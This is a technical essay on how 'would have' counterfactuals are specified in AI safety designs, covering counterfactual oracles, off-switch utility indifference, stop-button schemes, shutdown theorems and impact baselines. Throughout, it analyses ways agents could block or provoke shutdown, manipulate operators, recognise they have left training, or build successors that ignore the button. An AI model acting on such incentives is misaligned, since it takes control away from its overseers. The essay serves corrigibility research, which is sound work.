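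They would prefer an oracle that doesn't know it can affect anything, but expect one to be hard to build. A capable system might infer its situation from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". Erasure training is easier. It rewards the oracle only when people don't read its answers, but the oracle still knows that they usually do.

Researchers also disagree about systems trained on historical data alone. Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained on outcomes it couldn't affect to keep answering as if it couldn't affect them once it is in use. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists this situation among the ways a predictor might come to exploit its influence. The historical data fit the rules "forecast what will happen" and "forecast what would happen if nobody read this" equally well. Erasures can distinguish between them. An oracle following the first rule would tend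 to answer 10.5 for company 20, since people usually read its answers, and it would lose reward on every erased day, when the profit is 6.

Hudson also warns about selection outside training. Suppose a firm tries two oracles and keeps the one whose published forecasts are more accurate. The oracle that answers 6 is wrong by 1.8, and the one that answers 10.5 is exactly right. The firm therefore chooses the self-fulfilling oracle, even if neither oracle was rewarded for influencing anyone.

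Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design forbids this kind of selection, including choosing between versions of the predictor by their accuracy in use. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, times the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Their arguments that both numbers are small are informal, and nobody has yet measured either in a working system. So the theorem identifies what would have to be true for the predictor to be safe, but it doesn't show that training would produce a safe one.

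Hudson's own proposal lets predictors model their influence but gives them no advantage from using it. Two or more predictors forecast the outcome of each action a person might take, and each is scored on its accuracy minus the others' average accuracy. If one steers the person towards a more predictable action, the others' accuracy rises too, so it gains nothing. In small simulated environments, this training prevented manipulation. It also removed manipulation that models had already learned, and did so faster than taking away the incentive to manipulate.

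As with erasure, the scored forecast is the one whose condition comes true, because the person takes the action. The basic version never scores forecasts for the other actions, so moderate errors in those can go unpenalized. Hudson's proof also assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities.

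## Reading the compensation in an off-switch design

A counterfactual oracle receives its reward when its antecedent is true, whereas an off-switch design needs its counterfactual only when the antecedent is false. After someone presses the button and the agent stops, the design must credit the agent with the reward it would have received if nobody had pressed the button.

### Too little and too much

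Suppose an agent trades on a market. It gets 7 from its plan whatever the market does and 0 from a shutdown, and people press the shutdown button on half the days. The agent gets 3.5 on average. It would get 7 if it blocked the button, so it would give up anything less than 3.5 to do that. If the designer instead gives it a flat 12 for every shutdown, the agent gets 9.5 on average, and it could raise this to 12 by getting people to press the button every day, perhaps by frightening them.

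Soares and colleagues prove that for any action that makes a press of the off switch less likely, there is a shutdown reward low enough to make the agent choose that action, even if it otherwise lowers the agent's utility. The same holds for actions that make a press more likely, if the reward is high enough.

A payment of exactly 7 would remove both incentives here. But the designer usually doesn't know the right figure in advance, and it changes as the agent works. For example, an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has more to lose from a shutdown. The proposals therefore calculate the payment with a formula that contains the "would have".

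### Armstrong's detonator

In Armstrong's scenario, a person holds a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI that planned to defect would neutralize the detonator first. An AI that valued being blown up as much as defecting successfully would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail.

Let X be a chance event that sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1 and leaves them alone if it comes out as 0. Armstrong sorts the worlds in which X takes place into groups that share one history up to X. Each group E splits into E₁, where X came out as 1, and E₀, where it came out as 0. If U(S) is the average utility of the worlds in S, weighted by probability, then a world ω in E₁ gets the corrected utility

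v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

All other worlds keep their original utility u. The correction subtracts the agent's expected utility after an explosion and adds its expected utility after the same history without one. Both halves of the group now have an average utility of U(E₀), so the agent gains nothing by changing the probability of X.

This is the branching-histories reading of "would have", with the fork at X. Bad news that arrives before X is part of both E₁ and E₀, so the agent can't improve its compensation by linking the explosion to bad news.

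People couldn't sort possible worlds into these groups, and Armstrong warns that letting the AI do it may be dangerous. But the sorting can start out rough. Since X is independent of everything before it, the AI can correct several histories together and refine the correction once it learns to distinguish them.

Applying the correction a second time changes nothing, which gives some reason to hope that a self-modifying AI would keep it. But the AI might find other ways around it, such as raising the utility of defecting in worlds where X never happens, which the formula does not change.

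### The correction term

Soares and colleagues use a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a, people press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal utility function U_N and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down properly. If nobody presses, the agent receives U_N. If somebody presses, it receives U_S + f, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

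The agent obeys the button because f doesn't depend on what the agent does after the press. Its average utility is also the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up anything merely to make presses more or less frequent.

Unlike Armstrong's formula, this one has no chance event at which the alternative branches off from what actually happens. "No press" covers every case in which people leave the button alone, including those where they do so because things went well. That is why the agent in the coin example gained by building an arm to press its own button on tails.

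The same flaw can create worse incentives. If the programmers tend to shut the agent down after news it considers very good, the agent has a reason to change the programmers. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button then.

Soares and colleagues also find a fault in the second half of the formula. Suppose an agent runs a building site and writes the software for its machines. Programming the machines to stop when somebody presses the button lowers normal utility by 1. If they keep going after a press, U_S is lower by 1,000. But E[U_S | press; a] is also lower by 1,000, and the formula subtracts it, so f rises by 1,000 and cancels the loss. Only the loss of 1 from programming the machines to stop still counts, so the agent doesn't do it. A better reading of "no press" wouldn't help, because the fault comes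 from the term conditioned on a press.

### One market, three top-ups

The trading agent now chooses between two plans. The risky plan pays 10 in a good market and 0 in a bad one, each with probability 0.5. The safe plan pays 7 in either market. People press the button exactly when the market is bad. A shutdown is worth 0 by itself, so the designer compensates the agent with what its chosen plan would have paid if nobody had pressed the button.

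Without a button, the agent would choose the safe plan, since 7 is more than 5. The compensation is not supposed to change that choice.

For the safe plan, the top-up is 7 on any reading. For the risky plan, it depends on what "if nobody had pressed" means:

- If we condition on there being no press, we look only at days when the market was good. The plan pays 10 on those days, so the top-up is 10. The agent gets 10 in either market, and the plan is worth 10.
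- If we intervene to keep the button unpressed across all days, half of them still have a bad market. The plan pays 5 on average, so the top-up is 5. The agent gets 10 on good days and 5 on bad ones, and the plan is worth 7.5.
- If we ask the case-level question, we infer from the press that the market was bad today, hold that fixed, and suppose that nobody pressed. The plan pays 0, so the top-up is 0, and the plan is worth 5.

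| Reading | Top-up | Risky plan | Safe plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 10 | 10 | 7 | Risky |
| Intervention across cases | 5 | 7.5 | 7 | Risky |
| Case-level counterfactual | 0 | 5 | 7 | Safe |

Intervention gave the right answer for the hospital but fails here because of how the agent's total is made up. The total adds the real payoffs from unpressed days, which all had a good market, to a top-up that averages over good and bad markets. It therefore counts good days in full but treats bad days as average.

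The case-level top-up avoids this for any pattern of presses. Let y(u) be what the plan pays in case u if nobody presses. On unpressed days the agent earns y(u) anyway, and on pressed days the top-up gives it y(u), so

value of the plan = Σ_u P(u) · y(u)

The presses have dropped out of the formula. In the coin example, the agent's expected value would be 5 with or without the arm.

Case-level answers are often impossible to check, as in the drug trial, but this one is fairly easy because the market keeps running after the shutdown and anybody can look up the prices. Checking gets harder if the agent's trades would have moved those prices, or if the plan depended on a chance event that never happened. A designer can average over chance events that come after the press without restoring the risky plan's advantage, as long as she holds fixed what had already happened by then.

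Armstrong's formula does this if X comes late enough. Suppose that whenever people press, a quantum device blocks the signal one time in a hundred. Every history that reaches the device then already contains a bad market, so the plan yields 0 if the signal fails, and the top-up is 0. The formula of Soares and colleagues could do the same if it conditioned on the state of the market as well as on no press. But if people press in every bad market, the top-up is undefined unless something like the device supplies unpressed bad days to average over.

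### What the agent is indifferent to

All three top-ups make the agent indifferent to the press in some sense. With conditioning, pressed and unpressed days are both worth 10 on average. With intervention, a policy of pressing every day and a policy of never pressing would both be worth 5. With the case-level reading, each particular day is worth the same to the agent whether or not anybody presses.

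The difference matters once the agent has seen the market. The table shows the value of a day under the risky plan if the top-up stays at the figure calculated above for the first two readings.

| Reading | Good market, pressed | Good market, unpressed | Bad market, pressed | Bad market, unpressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Intervention across cases | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
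| Case-level counterfactual | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In a bad market, an agent with either of the first two top-ups wants someone to press the off-switch. An agent with the interventional top-up would also resist a press in a good market. Only the agent with the case-level top-up has no reason to interfere in either market.

If a lottery determined when the switch was pressed, regardless of the market, the risky plan would be worth 5 on all three readings and the agent would choose the safe one. Erasure protects the oracle in this way. An off-switch can't rely on a lottery, because people want to press it when something has gone wrong.

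Even the case-level agent plans as though nobody will press the switch. Suppose it can pay 0.9 for a coupon that pays 1 on days without a press. On days with a press, the top-up includes the 1 that the coupon would have paid, so the coupon always looks worth buying to the agent. If the switch is pressed on half of all days, the owners lose 0.4 a day on average. Soares and colleagues mention the same weakness in a version of Armstrong's method, which makes agents take bad gambles as if they had false beliefs.

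### Intervening on both sides of the button

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, does away with the top-up. As Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, present it, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The agent considers a world where the button stays unpressed and a world where somebody presses it, with weights that its own behaviour can't change. In the market case, the risky plan scores 5 and the safe plan 7 in the first world, and both score 0 in the second, so the agent chooses the safe plan. The interventional top-up failed because it mixed real unpressed days with imagined ones, whereas this formula uses only imagined days.

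Nothing cancels U_S any more either. The agent on the building site compares a loss of 1 in the first world with a loss of 1,000 in the second, so it makes its machines stoppable.

Carey and Everitt work out when each method keeps people in control. They want three things:

- The agent shuts down whenever somebody asks it to.
- People are vigilant, meaning that they ask whenever they should expect to be worse off if the agent continues.
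- Shutting the agent down never leaves people below a neutral level of utility, so the agent can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

The original utility indifference method requires that the agent can still obey after any first action it might favour. Causal indifference only requires that some obedient policy exists, because the agent has a reason to look for it. But both results assume that people will stay vigilant when the agent is indifferent, and Carey and Everitt give an example where this fails. The agent gets a small reward for manipulating its operator, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown when she needs one. Under either method the agent manipulates her, giving her an expected utility of −1/4, compared with 0 if it had shut down.

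This is partly because the intervention sets the request directly, which removes the agent's reason to influence the request but also its reason to care whether the real request is a good one.

### A finger on the button

Setting the button by intervention also makes the agent ignore evidence about whether it will be pressed. In *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility*, Ryan Carey (2018) imagines an agent that sees a person put a finger on the button, which almost always leads to a press. Someone then offers the agent a coupon that pays a dollar if the button stays unpressed. The coupon is worth about a cent, but an agent that gives both settings of the button equal weight, and values money equally in both, will pay up to 50 cents for it. Other traders could exploit this repeatedly.

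The second problem is more dangerous. In half of the cases the agent considers, a finger is on the button but the button stays unpressed, perhaps because it has jammed. People would then try to take the agent apart, so it has a reason to spend resources defending itself.

Conditional probability would take the finger into account, but it brings back the earlier fault. Arbital's entry on utility indifference considers an agent that gives its normal goal a fixed weight of 75% and evaluates that goal conditional on no press. If the agent buys a lottery ticket and commits to pressing the button if the ticket loses, it acts as if it had a 75% chance of winning, for the same reason that the arm was worthwhile in the coin example. With do(no press), the ticket's chances of winning stay low.

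Carey's repair keeps the interventions but changes their weights. The agent estimates how likely each combination of finger and button is under a fixed policy that it isn't optimising, and weights the imagined worlds by these estimates. Once it sees the finger, it gives little weight to the world where the button is jammed. However, an agent with a faulty model, the kind the off-switch exists for, might become certain that nobody will press the button, and so stop preparing for a press. Carey therefore gives the shutdown world a minimum weight. The agent then still overpays slightly for some bets, and Carey doubts that any method of this kind could avoid that while always giving shutdown some weight.

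### What people want to do

In *Stop button*, a 2021 forum post, the antecedent is about whether people try to press the button, rather than about the button itself. One part of the agent's score measures whether the button gets pressed and the agent stops, supposing that somebody tries to press it. The other measures how well the agent achieves its original goal, supposing that nobody tries. The agent calculates both parts by running its causal model of the world and repeatedly resetting the variable for what people want.

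This choice rewards the agent for keeping the button usable. An agent that blocks the way to the button does badly in the first part, since the people who try to press it fail, and one that presses the button itself does badly in the second. The new antecedent also gives the agent a reason to keep people alive, possibly in terrible conditions, because dead people can't try to press a button. The designer also has to settle whether "nobody tries" refers to all of humanity or only to the people nearby.

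The score doesn't cover machines the agent has already set going. In one of the post's scenarios, the agent stops when asked but its drones go on to kill everyone, and the agent still scores high on both parts.

Nate Soares raised a more basic objection in the discussion of the post. In training, the agent meets only people whose wishes are fixed in advance, whatever it does. Real people become alarmed when an AI does alarming things. A capable agent could notice this and conclude that it has left training, so its behaviour in training would be poor evidence of what it does next. Soares also suggested that it might scare people on purpose to find out which of the two imagined cases it was in.

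The post's author replied that an agent has no incentive to manipulate wishes that its actions never affected in training. That seems right, but it doesn't address the worry about unfamiliar conditions, and the author later accepted that purely counterfactual cases differ too much from real ones. The suggested repair starts from situations where people really do, or really don't, want to press the off-switch, and varies their wishes within each. This is more realistic, but the agent's policy affects which situations those are, so some of the problems with conditioning could return.

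Here the intervention has a definite meaning in the model, but the model has to predict the behavior of people who stay calm while an AI builds a fortress around its off-switch, and nobody has data on such people. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, a follow-up idea, would make this problem worse because it goes beyond a single button and rewards the agent for a causal link between what people want and what happens.

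### Two subagents with vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell's design divides the agent into two subagents. One pursues the normal goal and plans under do(no press), while the other pursues shutdown and plans under do(press). The agent takes an action only if both approve it, and otherwise takes a default action.

Each subagent is sure that the button will end up in its favoured state, so they can agree that whichever is right will take control, and each expects to gain from the agreement. The veto also stops the first subagent from building a successor that ignores the button, as long as doing so would leave the second subagent worse off than the default action would.

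In the market case, the first subagent prefers the safe plan by 7 to 5 and the second doesn't care, so the design makes the same choice as causal indifference. The design also has the same weakness with bets, because an outsider who knows that the finger predicts the press can win money from it.

The veto causes some of the design's difficulties. The default action has to be harmless, but doing nothing may suit the shutdown subagent so well that it vetoes everything else. The design also gives neither subagent a reason to protect the people who press the button, since each subagent believes that the button's state doesn't depend on those people.

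### Doing without the "would have"

Some learning algorithms tolerate interruptions without any explicit compensation. Arbital describes work by Orseau and Armstrong on agents that people sometimes force to take null actions. A Q-learning agent judges each state by the best action it could take next, even if an interruption makes it do something else, so interruptions don't teach it to avoid a state. SARSA learns from the action the agent actually took, so the agent may come to avoid places where people interrupt it. Updating SARSA as if the agent had taken the best action fixes this.

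So the learning rule still contains a counterfactual. Arbital also points out that these agents tolerate interruptions because they don't understand them, and that a more general AI probably would understand them.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves three theorems about why the problem is hard, none of which assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Under some fairly mild conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it can do so without giving anything up, and one that prefers to stop will try to get the button pressed.

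The second theorem explains why such preferences are hard to avoid. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short run or a long run. A useful agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it can compare every pair of options, each short run can be exactly as good as at most one long run. The agent therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, and each preference is a possible reason to interfere with the button.

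By the third theorem, patient agents will also accept losses to interfere. If an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it may give up the 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown tomorrow.

The theorems assume that an agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Agents with a correction term break this assumption, because the top-up for a shutdown depends on what they could have achieved otherwise. Thornley thinks this approach has some promise, but is exploring another that gives up *Completeness*, the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of options.

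An agent without Completeness can have a preferential gap, which differs from indifference. If you are indifferent between two jobs, an extra dollar a year for one should decide the matter, but it may not if you can't rank them. An agent could prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length and have gaps between all runs of different lengths. It would then have no preference about when people shut it down, so nobody would have to calculate what it would have earned.

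The same question arises when the agent chooses between gambles. It rarely knows when a shutdown will come, so it needs a rule for comparing plans. One natural rule compares the plans' yields conditional on each possible time of shutdown. In the market case, the risky plan yields 10 given no press and the safe plan 7, and both yield 0 given a press. This rule therefore favours the risky plan, as the conditional top-up did. Under do(no press), the risky plan yields 5 and the safe plan 7, so a comparison based on the intervention favours the safe plan.

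Gaps may also be hard to keep. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. We can picture the gap as two subagents, one that cares about pressed outcomes and one that cares about unpressed ones. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, the unpressed subagent gets 10 if nobody presses the button, and the pressed subagent gets 1 if somebody does. In the second, the figures are swapped. If people press half the time in both, each subagent expects 2.75. If the subagents agree to prevent the press in the first situation and cause it in the second, each expects 5. The agent as a whole then manipulates the button, although neither subagent could have imposed this on the other.

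Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, removes the need to compensate an agent for being shut down by ranking its objectives. Deferring to people comes first, followed by preserving their access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and finally the task. The weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. The off-switch game is a simple model in which an agent can let a person decide whether to switch it off. Nayebi proves that the ranking works exactly for a single round of this game, even when the agent and the person each see only part of the situation.

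Without a top-up, the trading agent would compare what the plans earn when people press the button in bad markets, which is 5 for the risky plan and 3.5 for the safe one. It would choose the risky plan if the higher objectives ranked the plans equally. The button would then have changed the agent's choice of plan, which the compensation was meant to prevent. The agent wouldn't have misread a counterfactual, because the shutdown does leave both plans with nothing in a bad market.

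Nayebi's fourth objective, low impact, extends attainable utility preservation, so it probably also compares actions with a baseline action, which would again raise questions about what counts as doing nothing. A mistake in that baseline would do less damage than a mistake in a compensation term, because low impact ranks below deference and can't outweigh it.

Obedience also involves a counterfactual. Carey and Everitt define it as shutting down with certainty under do(request), which covers requests that nobody makes. Unlike a top-up, this condition is easy to test in a simple system, because somebody can press the button and see whether the agent stops.

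## Finding the vagueness that is left

Nobody can test most "would have" clauses by pressing a button, so a lot depends on how the designer specifies them. Choosing a semantic theory is only part of specifying them. A designer who decides to intervene in a causal model still has to say which variable to set, what value to give it, and which known facts to keep.

### The juror who has to forget a brawl

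Armstrong's post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* works through these choices using a trial. RM is on trial for killing Tybalt C. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge replies that this conviction is spent, and tells the jury to reason as if RM had not been in the brawl. A juror who believed in the brawl would think RM almost certainly had a bad character, and on the other evidence a man of bad character is almost certainly guilty. Armstrong describes four ways to obey the judge:

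- **Causal.** The juror cuts the brawl off from its causes and sets it to "false". But the journalist and the judge still said what they said. The likeliest explanation for their talk of a brawl that never happened is a conspiracy, and nobody needs a conspiracy to frame a guilty man, so the juror concludes that RM is innocent.
- **Evidential.** The juror sets the brawl to "false" without cutting anything, so its usual causes need explaining too. Suppose RM has a Montague gang tattoo and everyone in that gang fought. The juror may end up believing in a mad tattooist who tattoos people in their sleep.
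- **Closest world.** The juror also gives up some observations, and imagines a trial where nobody mentioned a brawl and RM had no tattoo. This requires a measure of distance between worlds.
- **Closest model.** Some jurors would have to give up too much. An old friend of RM may have watched him plan the brawl and then seen it happen. The friend instead imagines how a juror who knew nothing about RM would follow the instruction.

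In the last reading, what to forget depends on why someone is asking. Most people can easily suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, but a palaeontologist knows too much about the true date, 66 million years ago, to do so easily. If the question came up because a television commentator gave the wrong figure, she can ignore the fossils and imagine that the commentator is reliable. If the question is about a conspiracy of palaeontologists to hide the date, she has to forget what she knows about her colleagues.

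The causal reading leads to a conspiracy because the juror removes the brawl first and then explains the remarks. In a case-level counterfactual, she first uses everything she heard to infer the background, which includes no conspiracy. She then removes the brawl and runs events forward, so nobody mentions a brawl. Yet this can also defeat the judge's purpose. If men brawl because they have a bad character, she infers from the brawl that RM has a bad character and keeps that inference after removing the brawl.

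One commenter on the post suggests handing the decision to a subagent that receives only the permitted observations. A designer can withhold a transcript from a program, whereas a person can't forget on demand what a journalist told them. The counterfactual then becomes a list of evidence that a reviewer can check, although someone still has to notice when an item on the list reveals something meant to be withheld, as the tattoo reveals the brawl.

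### Turning an arrow round

Armstrong also uses the tattoo to show that the causal reading depends on how someone drew the graph. If gang membership leads men to brawl, the juror cuts the arrow from membership to the brawl, and RM remains a member. She has to believe that RM is in the gang, that everyone in the gang fought, and that RM didn't. If the brawl was instead an initiation ceremony, the arrow runs from the brawl to membership and she doesn't cut it, so RM is no longer a member.

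Some invented figures show how much the answers differ. Suppose one man in ten belongs to the gang, and all the members fought but nobody else did. Every member has the tattoo, and the mad tattooist has given it to one non-member in a thousand. The juror sees RM's tattoo and sets the brawl to "false". On the first graph, the probability that RM is a member is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about 99%. On the second it is 0, and RM certainly got his tattoo from the tattooist. Both graphs fit every record of who fought, who belonged and who had a tattoo.

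Armstrong calls such graphs equivalent, and adds that most laws of physics work in both directions of time. Calling them equivalent seems too strong here. The graphs imply different answers to whether a recruit would have joined the gang if the police had kept him at home that night, and an experiment could settle which answer is right. So uncertainty about an arrow's direction is often due to ignorance rather than vagueness. The direction becomes vague when the variables overlap, for example if fighting alongside the gang is part of what people mean by belonging to it.

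### Two treatments that save equally many

Even with an agreed graph, the designer must choose which action to compare against. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

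Richens and colleagues use a measure like the harm rate in the surgery example, except that it also counts how much worse off each patient is than under a default action:

expected harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))]

If survival counts as 1 and the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because it kills a fifth of patients and half of those would have recovered on their own.

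That 0.1 depends on the assumption that the fatal reaction is independent of whether a patient would have recovered. Without that assumption, the value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and as in the drug trial, survival rates can't narrow the range. Richens and colleagues assume that the causal model is known.

Changing the default can reverse the ranking. Suppose we use treatment 2 as the default because the clinical guidelines prescribe it. Treatment 2 now has a harm of 0. Treatment 1 has a harm of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, because most patients who die under it would have survived treatment 2. An agent that subtracts harm from the survival rate would choose treatment 1 with the first default and treatment 2 with the second.

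Another of their examples has no uncertainty about the facts. Alice has some golf clubs and doesn't give them to Bob, who would have been happier with them. If she owes him nothing, the natural default is that she keeps them, and she hasn't harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and the harm is whatever the clubs are worth to him. In both cases the causal model is that Bob has the clubs if and only if Alice gives them to him, and only what she owes him differs.

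The same is true of which effects to count. Suppose Alice steals one dollar from Bob just before Eve would have stolen two, and this prevents Eve's theft. Now suppose instead that Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice prevents it the only way she can, by shooting him so that he dies painlessly. Both stories have the same causal model with different labels, and in both Bob ends up better off than if Alice had done nothing. Yet many people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story but not in the second. To get the first verdict we have to hold Eve's behaviour fixed and count only Alice's direct effect, and to get the second we have to let Eve respond. No formula that uses only the causal model and Bob's utilities can give both verdicts.

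### Can a baseline be free of values?

A designer can write down a baseline without mentioning values, such as "no current reaches the robot's motors", and what follows from it is then a factual question. But a shop robot with this baseline would incur no penalty for keeping golf clubs that a customer had paid for. As with the car on the curve, the comparison is well defined but isn't the one people want.

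The choice of variables raises the same issue. Arbital's *Low impact* calls the question of which variables matter "value-laden", and gives the example of an AI that has to paint all cars pink. It is fine if people notice that their cars are pink, but not if the AI used self-replicating nanomachines as paint and they go on replicating, as they might. Both are further effects of a finished task. One could try to separate them without using values by exempting any effect that most ways of doing the task would share, but this would let an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant release a typical amount of radioactivity, when we want it to release as little as possible.

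Arbital also describes two AIs that share a task, where each would do all of it if the other did nothing. Each has almost no impact compared with its own null action, though together they may have a huge one. This has the same structure as the two thieves example. Holding the other AI's behaviour fixed would reveal the impact, but as the neighbour's fence example showed, holding other people's behaviour fixed also means not counting whatever the agent gets them to do.

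Doing without a baseline creates its own problem, which Richens and colleagues illustrate with an investment. Alice has put $80 into the stock market and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant could raise or lower her stake, cancel the investment and return the $80, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return. An assistant that maximises the average return minus a penalty for variance never makes the trade, however large the penalty. It either changes her stake or cancels the investment, because its objective penalises the market's ups and downs as if the assistant had caused them. Comparing each action with leaving the investment alone solves this problem.

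So a baseline that depends on values can still be useful. Arbital suggests that an imperfect impact measure could sort a plan's side effects by size and show the large ones to the operators, who would decide which to allow. People would settle the doubtful cases as they arise, much as they do in conversation.

### When the agent could not have done otherwise

Null-action baselines also assume that the agent could have done nothing. Suppose its program always gives the same output for the same input, and today's output is "carry the vase". Given the program and the input, the null action is mathematically impossible. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes this problem as the agent asking what would happen if f(x) = c, when in fact f(x) = b.

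This doesn't affect designs whose antecedent lies outside the agent's program. The gas can block a signal, a lottery can hide an answer, and a person can leave a button alone. But if the antecedent is impossible, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, and the standard semantic theories make every conclusion true. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, compares this to saying that all the zebras in an office are wearing trousers, which is trivially true if the office has no zebras. Likewise, if there are no worlds where the program outputs "null", then the vase is intact in all of them and broken in all of them.

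Some philosophers accept this as an account of English. Whales are mammals by nature, so presumably they couldn't have been fish. In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Williamson points out that orthodox semantics therefore makes it true both that whales would behave differently if they were fish and that they would behave exactly as they do if they were fish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defends the orthodox view and says the two claims seem to conflict because of a rule of thumb that usually works. Even if this view is right about English, it can't supply a baseline.

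Trivially true conditionals can also mislead an agent that uses them to choose. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs about what it gets from each action, takes the five if it finds a proof that the five leads to more money, and otherwise takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

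1. If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the five.
2. The first half of P would then be true. So would the second half, because in the logic it uses, an "if" sentence with a false antecedent is true.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P.

Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five, so thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake. An agent with an impact penalty might similarly prove that the valley would have flooded if it had done nothing, and so flood it without a penalty.

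Impossible worlds are one remedy. Philosophers usually treat them as abstract descriptions of ways things could not have been, such as sets of sentences. We can then ask what holds at the closest world where the program outputs "null", whether or not that world is possible. This requires a measure of closeness for impossible worlds, and philosophers disagree about whether an impossible world can ever be closer than a possible one.

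An example that Kocurek takes from Vander Laan suggests that an impossible world can be closer than a possible one. A student's program prints "Contradiction!" if it finds a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. "If it printed 'Contradiction!', Peano arithmetic would be consistent" sounds false. But Peano arithmetic is still consistent in a possible world where faulty hardware prints the word. For the sentence to be false, an impossible world where the program works correctly and finds a contradiction has to be closer than the possible world with the fault.

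An AI's baseline involves the same choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, it would give up a lot to be reset. Similarly, if the baseline must be a possible world where the robot stands still, the robot in that world may be damaged. An impossible world could keep the robot in working order, but there is no agreed way to rank impossible worlds. Rasmussen's *Counterpossibles and the nature of impossible worlds* also reports Bjerring's objection that adding impossible worlds gives the wrong verdict on many sentences.

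### Cutting the action off from the program

An intervention avoids the contradiction by replacing the equation for the action, so it doesn't matter what the program would have output. This works only if the model has a variable for the action that is separate from the program. Soares and Fallenstein call causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by such interventions, "underspecified" for this reason. An accurate description of a computer contains transistors, and someone has to decide which of them make up "the action". Treating the action as a single variable can also lose information, such as the fact that some actions take more computation than others and might overheat the machine.

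Copies of a program cause another difficulty. Suppose a thousand farms around a lake use pump controllers that run the same program on the same input, and the fish die if more than 500 farms pump. If we set one controller to "off", the other 999 keep pumping and the fish still die, so each controller counts as having no impact on the fish. But the controllers can't give different outputs. Soares and Fallenstein make this point with two identical agents that each choose whether to cooperate. An intervention changes one agent's choice and holds the other's fixed, which is logically impossible.

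*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes changing everything that depends on the output of the same decision procedure. It says nobody has a satisfying account of how to do this, but calls the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". That seems right for the pumps, because the designer can use one variable for the program's output and connect it to all thousand pumps, so that setting it to "off" saves the fish. It is much less clear which programs should change together when they are merely similar.

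The designer has an advantage over the agent here. *Embedded Agency* points out that decision problems look easy from outside because whoever states them has already solved most of the problem by dividing the world into an agent and a slot where the agent goes. An agent that learns about the world for itself, including its own program, may not make that division.

### A specification instead of a theory

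Holtman replies to all of this that causal models in a design are "agent specifications, not theories about the world". Suppose that in a model of a dice game, the score is the sum of two dice, and a player throws two ones but records 12. This refutes the model if it is a theory of the game, but if it specifies the rules, the player has made a mistake. Similarly, a designer can draw a second diagram and stipulate that the agent must plan in the world it defines. The designer isn't claiming anything about what would really have happened, so the vagueness of English doesn't affect the design.

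This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the meaning of "would have" prevents a design from being precise, but specifications can also leave things open. In one of Holtman's examples, the red die has a six on every side in the counterfactual world, and the probability that the counterfactual score beats the actual one is given as 5/6. That is correct if the green die lands the same way in both worlds, but if each world has its own throw, the probability is 20/27, or about 74%. Holtman's definitions give the probabilities within each diagram but leave out how the green dice in the two diagrams are connected. The noon coin example has the same gap.

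When the agent learns its model from data, a further problem is matching the model's variables to real things. Holtman requires the learned model to be a "good enough approximation" of the agent's actual environment, and lets the application determine what counts as good enough. In one example, a designer wants paperclips but can only reward the number that a sensor reports. The specification defines exactly what the agent should maximise, but it can be very unclear whether a bent piece of wire that triggers the sensor is a paperclip. McDonald's point about causal models also applies, since a specification can be exact even when its equations hold only for some of the ways things could go.

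The action variable in a learned model can fail to match the robot's real action. Holtman describes a model that contains a copy of the agent's own hardware and predicts the robot's movements from that copy. The action the planner puts in has no effect on the prediction, but the model can still fit every past observation because the hardware has always chosen the robot's actions. If a designer computed do(action = null) in such a model, it would predict that the robot carries on as before. The predicted difference between acting and doing nothing would be zero, so the impact penalty would be zero whatever the robot did.

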